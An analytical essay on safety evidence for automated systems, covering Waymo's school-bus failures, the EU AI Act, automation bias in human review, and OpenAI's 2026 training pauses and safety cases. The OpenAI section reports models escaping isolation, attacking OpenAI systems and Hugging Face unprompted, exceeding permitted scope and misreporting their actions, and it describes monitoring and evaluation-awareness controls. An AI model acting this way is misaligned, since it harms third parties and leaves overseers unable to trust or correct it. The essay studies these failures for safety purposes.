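Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, this feature caused some cars that had stopped for a school bus to drive on, because the software wrongly calculated that they were in its way. The feature existed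 before the release but had not caused this behaviour.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had opened an investigation on 17 October, before the updates began. It did so because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

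The Austin school district, which had cameras on its buses, documented 19 violations by late November. In one, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

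The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused the district's request. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall recorded the defect without changing the cars.

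*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January 2026, at least four of them after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed one of the violations in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

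The November update was meant to fix a fault that made cars drive on when their software classified them as blocking the bus. This car did stop, but the person helping it made the mistake. The update may have completely removed the fault it targeted but left another way for the same thing to happen. A hospital that has a nurse check the triage assistant's doubtful cases should expect some failures of this kind too, especially if the nurse sees only a short question and has many others waiting.

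On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the query is not a finding and that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents. The query replaced NHTSA's earlier evaluation. The NTSB had expected its own investigation to last until early 2027.

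The fix may have reduced the failure rate even though most of the incidents came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. Outsiders would need to know how many incidents there were, and how often the cars met a stopped bus, to work out the rate. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The cars could collect that many within weeks, but any failure during the test would put schoolchildren at risk.

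Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers do, and this may well be true. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and Waymo cites a figure of more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But people drive far more miles there than Waymo's cars do, so the raw counts don't show which do better.

The Austin violations caused no collisions, so they do not appear in Waymo's crash statistics. The cars could pass stopped buses every week and still have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If one of these violations had killed a child, it would have been the fourth serious crash, and the figure would have fallen only to 93%.

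### Why supporters thought the risk was acceptable

Supporters of deployment argue that delay also causes harm, and Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. This argument justifies releasing a car that is already somewhat safer, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular car is, and the early miles were too few to show this. At today's human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet must drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

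Waymo expanded in stages, so the evidence about serious injuries grew along with the number of people at risk. In February 2023, it reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). If its cars had been five times as dangerous as human drivers, a million miles would have led to about one serious crash. The harm would have been real but limited, and Waymo would have had a warning before the next hundred million miles.

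The cars also don't have to drive everywhere. Engineers classify Waymo's system as Level 4, which means it drives without human help only in certain places and conditions, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Developers can therefore respond to a failure by restricting where and when the cars drive, even before they know how to fix the problem. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road and slowed down, but still drove into the water. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day the company restricted driving where and when flooding was likely, while it was still working on a final remedy.

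Narrowing the conditions in which a car can drive works only if developers choose the right limits. That same April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and lifted the restriction on 25 June, after it had begun installing new software. As with the school buses, the first response covered the cases people had already seen, and the failure then recurred in a slightly different form.

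Stopping is a good fallback for one car on a quiet street, but a much worse one when many cars do it at once. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. The traffic lights had gone out, which confused the cars all at the same time.

Regulators also have to learn about failures, and US rules require companies to report crashes. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash-reporting rules don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. In Austin, much of the evidence of such passes came from bus cameras that the school district had installed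 to catch human drivers.

Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so it can install a fix quickly once it has one. The school-bus update reached the whole fleet in 12 days. If a company is slower, a regulator has some leverage because companies have legal duties after a product is on the market, though in this case the software update came before the recall.

### What carries over to other systems

A death on the road is irreversible, but a single crash rarely kills more than a few people, so society can learn from it and change the cars before many more crashes happen. This approach doesn't work for a system whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe, such as one that controls a chemical plant beside a city. Even in a small pilot, where such a system runs less often, one failure could do just as much harm. Its developers therefore need to physically limit what it can do, or have strong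 evidence that it is safe before they first switch it on.

Cars with the same software can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone can correct it. Eight weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the end of the update. At 3,000 encounters a week, the fleet would have met stopped school buses 24,000 times in that period. This delay, counted in encounters, is k in Christiano's formula for low-stakes decisions, and it grows with the fleet even if engineers work just as fast. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, about 15,000 times as many as Waymo's cars did at their early 2026 pace. If one developer's software did all that driving, a fault that now leads to 20 incidents before it is fixed would lead to about 300,000.

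Waymo needs to build and maintain more cars to cover more roads at once, which slows its expansion. A language model can go from a trial to millions of users in a day. It expands in stages only if its developers choose to, and competition gives them a reason not to. If they publish the model's weights, they can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

The hospital could copy much of Waymo's approach. It could limit the triage assistant to adults at one clinic, expand only after a set number of checked cases, and measure how often its own nurses send heart attack patients home, so that it has a human benchmark. The hospital would have more trouble finding a safe way for the assistant to stop. A car can usually wait at the side of the road, but a patient with chest pain loses time if she gets no answer. The assistant would have to pass her to someone who can respond at once, and on a busy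 night there may be nobody available.

The hospital would also find out about the assistant's failures later, if at all. A crash leaves a damaged car, sensor data and often a police report. If a man follows the assistant's advice, stays at home and dies in his sleep, his family may never mention the conversation to the doctor who signs the death certificate. To count such cases, the hospital would have to look up what happened to every patient the assistant told to stay at home.

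## The European Union's rules for high-risk AI decisions

In the European Union, the triage assistant's developer will have a legal duty to find out how it performs with real patients. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers who sell a system for a use that the Act classes as high-risk must look for risks and reduce them, test the system against thresholds they set beforehand, let people overrule it, and monitor it after release. The Act doesn't require them to prove that the system is safe. For most high-risk uses, the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

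### Which decisions count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses. They include software that filters job applications, decides who gets into a university, scores people's creditworthiness, sets the price of their health insurance, or helps the police judge whether evidence is reliable. The list also includes emergency patient triage systems because, according to the Act's preamble, they "make decisions in very critical situations for the life and health of persons".

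An AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that must undergo an outside assessment under existing EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. A safety component is a part meant to prevent harm, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently counts as a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could produce carbon monoxide. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws that are due to take on similar requirements.

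For the uses in Annex III, classification depends on the purpose the developer intends. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines exclude a system whose intended purpose isn't on the list, but a developer can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. The triage assistant is therefore high-risk, while a general chat assistant that a patient asks about chest pain usually isn't, even though a bad answer from either could kill the patient.

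The high-risk category is also broader than "high-stakes" when that term means a single failure can't be undone. A bank, for example, can correct a wrongly refused loan if somebody notices. The same general duties apply to the bank's software and to the triage assistant, so their effect depends almost entirely on how strictly each developer interprets them.

The main duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components.

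A system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its maker may keep selling copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone, since all the duties apply after a major redesign, even one meant to fix a dangerous failure.

### What the developer has to show

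Article 9 sets out the central duty. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must reduce these as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against the rest, and tell users which risks remain. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and any new risks that appear in data from real use. The duty covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or the information they provide.

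After these steps, the residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't define "acceptable" or name the judge, but the developer runs the process and so decides first. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes to link the term to an older principle in safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer who follows this principle keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This works well when people can estimate the size of a hazard, but when nobody has thought of a failure, the developer has nothing to compare the cost with.

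Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This is close to what the reactor engineers did, and setting the threshold first stops a developer from choosing one that the results already meet. But the Act specifies no threshold or confidence level. The triage assistant's 520 error-free answers would therefore pass if its developer had chosen a limit of 1 missed heart attack in 100, but fail if the limit were 1 in 1,000. Article 9 also does not specify how much longer a second test must be if the system fails the first.

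Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. But accuracy is an average. If 1 message in 100 comes from someone having a heart attack, an assistant that sends all of these people home and answers everyone else correctly is 99% accurate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares Article 15 with machine learning research to help those who write standards and design measurements define its terms technically.

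### How far the standards have come

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and developers who follow one are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The draft standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228. DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the German standards body's summary, explains that developers will have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The Act doesn't specify them either, so developers will have to choose the levels themselves.

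The rules reasonably leave out a single numerical limit, because one number would probably not suit both exam marking and heart attack triage. Separate standards for particular uses could set limits, as the reactor's requirement of 1 in 1,000 did. Until they do, two companies can sell triage assistants with very different limits and both claim to comply.

The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the drafters finished their text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The national standards bodies received it for comment in May 2026, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and DIN took comments from the German public until 11 November. To save time, the European bodies plan to skip the usual final vote if the responses are positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to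 Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that comments will then have to wait for the next version. A weakness that reviewers have already pointed out could therefore remain in the first version.

### Who checks

Developers assess their own systems for nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and triage. Article 43 requires an "internal control" procedure without a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products. Under this procedure, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer checks its own quality management and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses.

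The triage assistant may well face a stricter check, because software that advises patients on symptoms can also be a medical device. The Omnibus clarifies that if it is, the developer follows the procedure in the medical device rules, which often involves a notified body, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. No similar second law requires an outside assessment of a credit-scoring system. Such a system also can't use the Act's exception for systems with little influence on a decision, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in its guide *High-risk AI systems*.

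A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A developer could therefore plan monthly retraining and never repeat the assessment, even though each round can change the failure rate. The exception covers only changes in performance that the developer predicted, so an unexpected drop in safety should fall outside it, but someone has to measure the drop to know that it happened.

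### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will publish a voluntary one by September 2027. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, according to Springlex, so developers may learn least about some of the uses where a mistake can deprive a person of their freedom.

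Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death, to the authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the developer or the user organisation learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, deaths and injuries are reported under the medical device rules instead.

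These deadlines begin when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a death may never be reported if nobody connects it with the assistant's advice. A near miss, like those with the school buses in Austin, doesn't count as a serious incident.

Credit scoring has a different problem, which is that a lender soon learns which borrowers fail to repay but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If the software wrongly rejects everyone who was paid in cash at a previous job, the repayment data will still look excellent. To discover the mistake, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants at random or check their later records with other lenders.

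### Failures that a compliant system could still have

Suppose the triage assistant's developer takes the Act seriously. It chooses a limit of 1 in 1,000 for heart attack patients sent home, collects 3,000 new and representative descriptions, and gets no failures. It argues that the residual risk is acceptable because nurses on the telephone line miss more heart attacks than that. Several kinds of failure could still get through:

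| Duty | What the developer shows | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risks | A list of dangers, with a measure against each | The patient who asks how many of her husband's heart pills to take |
| Testing | 3,000 descriptions with no failure | A pasted pharmacy message that makes the assistant say "stay at home" |
| Accuracy | A declared figure, such as 98% | A group of patients too small to affect the average |
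| Monitoring | Follow-up of patients who got advice | A death that nobody links to the assistant |

If one patient in 50,000 pastes in such a pharmacy message, the test will probably miss it, and one hospital might not see a case for years. But if hospitals across Europe used the assistant for a million people with heart attacks, about 20 of them would send the message and stay at home.

The developer wouldn't necessarily have broken the law. Whether the question about heart pills was "reasonably foreseeable" is open to argument, and a court could decide that a competent pharmacist would have foreseen it. Once the first case comes to light, the risk is known and the developer must deal with it, but as with driverless cars, that is too late if even one case is unacceptable.

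### What happens when people review AI advice

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight, particularly to address risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, overrule its output and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of this provision, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that good safeguards will need more experiments on how people work with AI.

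Existing experiments suggest that people often fail to catch an automated aid's mistakes. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they could see from reliable instruments that it was wrong.

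Experts do better than students when an AI system is wrong, but they still make too many mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

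Explanations and training have had disappointing results as remedies for reliance on faulty AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written cases to 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73% correctly unaided. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut this by about 11 percentage points, and showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the model made no significant difference. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73%, against 85% for those whose advice contained no errors. The course may have helped, which the study couldn't test without an untrained group, but it didn't stop flawed advice from lowering the doctors' scores.

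All of these studies planted errors far more often than a good system would make them. That probably makes the results look better than real use in one respect, because people also miss more when there is less to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools:

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
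|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in a clinic. They added 50 mammograms with cancer to the ordinary workload of a screening centre over several months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

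The hospital's nurse would be looking for much rarer targets than any of these people. Suppose 1% of the patients who write are having a heart attack, and the assistant tells 1 in 1,000 of those to stay at home. If it tells half of all patients to stay at home, one in 50,000 "stay at home" messages is a missed heart attack. A nurse who reads 200 of these messages a day will see a missed heart attack about once every 250 working days, and in all the other messages she checks, the assistant will be right about heart attacks.

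Nobody has measured how many errors people miss at that rate, and reading messages differs from searching pictures. If the nurse missed 30% of the errors, the figure from the screening centre, she would cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300, and seven in ten of those patients would get help. That is a far smaller improvement than the reactor's backup system provides. The 30% is also only a rough guide and probably optimistic, because the nurse reads the same odd description that misled the assistant.

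Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". His criticism seems right about how people use Article 14, but it isn't an argument against having human reviewers.

### When review helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI alone was more accurate. A nurse is therefore most useful for the kinds of message she handles better than the assistant, such as those from patients she knows, and the hospital should send her those instead of every message.

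The nurse also needs evidence the assistant doesn't have, which she can get by phoning the patient or opening the medical record. If she sees only the patient's message and the proposed reply, she can do little more than agree. The students in the flight simulator had independent evidence and often ignored it, so the order of work matters too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Users liked these designs least, which may explain why few products have them.

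Haste can also cause errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) showed that allowing corrections doesn't solve the problem in harder searches. The remote assistant who misjudged the school bus in Austin had a car waiting in traffic, which may have added pressure to answer quickly.

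A reviewer must also be able to overrule the system without being penalized. Article 14 gives her the legal power to do this, but she will use it less if her manager counts how many patients she calls in unnecessarily. Because the assistant makes only one real error a year, nearly every time she overrules it about a heart attack will look like a mistake afterwards.

The hospital can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. Suppose it adds 20 invented heart attack messages, each with a wrong "stay at home" reply, to the nurse's 200 a day, and removes them before any reach a patient. After 15 working days she has seen 300 of them. If she caught them all, her miss rate for such messages is below 1% by the 3/p rule. The planted errors may also keep her alert. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people missed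 fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The method takes about a tenth of her reading time and covers only errors that somebody thought to invent.

The Act doesn't require any such measurement of the reviewer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal by a researcher named Green that comes closer. It would require an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system, and win democratic approval for it, instead of relying on the individual who oversees it. Article 14 itself requires more than one reviewer only when a system identifies people from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

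Credit scoring meets these conditions for human review better than triage does. A bank can delay a refusal for a day while an employee checks payslips the software didn't have, and so catch a wrong decision before it harms anyone. A patient with chest pain can't wait a day for the nurse, so the hospital would do better to have the assistant call the patient in first and leave any decision to send them home to the nurse.

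## OpenAI's withheld model and its move to safety cases

The EU's AI Act mostly leaves developers to judge whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI had to make that judgement several times in the second half of 2026, about models that work on long computer tasks with little supervision. It paused training twice, withheld a model that had failed its tests, and began asking for written safety arguments before its most advanced training runs could continue.

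### From the July attack to the September pause

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do and relied on isolation to contain them. The models got past these controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. California later sued OpenAI over the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking for around two and a half days.

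OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models (its most capable ones) could execute code or use tools with internet access. It resumed the runs one by one as it secured them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the wider slowdown that followed. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned run until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

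Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor some runs in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

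On 20 September, a research model in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

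### The model that failed its tests

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot. OpenAI had planned to launch Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

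The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a difficult task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's explanation that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to keep going can treat a missing permission much like a missing password. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but if persistence was responsible, the case resembles that of the models trained to sound warm, which also became less accurate.

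OpenAI had also identified deception as a failure long before. It had been training models against it since at least 2025, and its own tests showed large reductions. In August it said it was extending its training for honesty. A newer model still did worse on deception. Progress against a known failure in one model therefore doesn't guarantee progress in the next, even at the same company.

### What a failed test and a passed test can justify

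OpenAI had good reason to withhold the model after those results, but clean results would have been a much weaker reason to release it.

In its runs of July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. Suppose a customer can accept such actions in only 1 run in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing ten or more in 122 runs is far below one in a trillion, so the customer can reject the system. But if all 122 runs had been clean, the 3/p rule would have put the upper limit at about 1 in 41, which is far too high for the customer to approve the system.

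Withholding a sound model costs the developer some revenue and makes users wait longer, but releasing an unsound one may cause irreversible harm. If the second mistake were 100 times as bad as the first, release would make sense only if the probability that the model is unsound were below about 1%.

Suppose that this probability is 5% before testing, and that an unsound model fails the test 60% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. A failure raises the probability to 24%, but a pass lowers it only to 2.3%, which is still too high. Getting below 1% would take three passes in a row on independent tests, and the tests aren't independent if the model recognises all of them.

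*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks and let some employees use. That same summer, the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used these failures to build new tests. Giving employees access first was sensible, because a small group encountered the failures before the public did.

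A failed test can also mislead. In OpenAI's Codex study, models did worse in the test than in real work, so a developer could withhold a model that users would have found reliable. A single failure also can't be enough reason to withhold a model, because then no model would ever be released. Mint reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Whether that should have prevented the release depends on what the model can access in use and what would stop an attack.

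OpenAI plans to keep refining the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. If a later version passes the tests that this one failed, the pass will be weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been, for the reason Littlewood and Wright gave about repeated tests of reactor software.

### How people build a safety case

A developer who wants to release a system despite imperfect tests needs some way to combine the test results with other evidence, which is the purpose of a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment followed.

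A safety case has a claim, a setting in which the claim is supposed to hold, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. One for the triage assistant might look like this:

- **Setting:** adults who write to one clinic during the day, with a nurse who phones every patient before the assistant's "stay at home" advice takes effect.
- **Claim:** together, the assistant and the nurse send home fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the patients who are having a heart attack.
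- **Argument:** the assistant sends home fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, and the nurse catches at least nine in ten of those.
- **Evidence:** the assistant answered 3,000 new descriptions without a failure, and the nurse caught all 30 errors that the hospital had planted among her messages.

By the 3/p rule, each piece of evidence supports its own half of the argument with 95% confidence. The argument is weakest in the step from the evidence to the claim, because the hospital invented the 30 planted errors, and the assistant's real errors may be much harder for the nurse to spot. A reviewer who saw only the test results could easily miss this gap, but it is fairly obvious in a written argument.

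Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI in which a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, without any argument in between. "No risk" doesn't follow from a set of tests, and writing out the missing argument would force the developer either to justify the inference or to make a smaller claim.

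In their influential paper *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of advanced AI should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. "Safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also conceded that it was unclear what safety cases for frontier AI would look like.

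Their proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on someone else's frontier model, and the triage assistant's developer may well be one of them. The developer can write a safety case for its own product, but the company that trained the underlying model has the training records. If those records stay private, the safety case the hospital gets will lack evidence about how the underlying model was trained.

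### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke. They call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. Ideally, these documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI describes that as an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

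This is a fair description of the problem. An engineer who makes a slightly larger jet engine can reuse much of what she learned from the smaller one. A more capable AI model may do things that no earlier model could, and the old evidence doesn't cover them. But the admission also means that AI safety cases don't deserve the trust that aviation's have earned.

Many of the requirements concern training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should check training data by hand and with AI agents. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because they might penalise it for writing down a bad plan, and it could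 then learn to follow the plan without writing it down.

Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. They should be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, for instance into another model's training data, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior people review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. Managers in charge of the training are accountable for the safety case and incident response, and this counts in their performance reviews.

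The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a process that extends to release. A model goes through three stages (research, use by employees, and release to outsiders) and needs a safety review before it can advance. Four layers of protection apply throughout, but OpenAI relies on different ones at different stages. During research it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of isolation so that it can find weaknesses first.

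OpenAI has to loosen a model's isolation once employees start using it for real work. IT之家 explains that the model may then reach the internet and the company's messages and code, so safety depends more on alignment and live monitoring. This part of the process deserves the most scrutiny because OpenAI doesn't fully trust alignment during training, yet relies on it more as the model gains more access. The reviews between stages are supposed to establish that this trust has become justified, but much of their evidence comes from tests with the same weaknesses that made OpenAI cautious.

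OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own switch. This is a clear improvement, but it shortens only the delay after somebody decides to stop a model. In September, the whole delay after the alert was about two and a half hours.

### The objection from safety engineers

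Feakins and colleagues think much of the work on AI safety cases uses the name but leaves out most of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and revise it until the system is taken out of service. They identify hazards, decide what level of risk they can accept, and change the design to meet it. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases as justifications for releasing a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing bad enough to stop the release, and then writes up why the release is justified.

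They draw a comparison with aerospace. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, not merely because it didn't crash when they tested it. Similarly, the common argument that AI should have safety cases because nuclear power and aviation have them works only if developers carry over the techniques that made safety cases useful in those industries, as Feakins and colleagues point out.

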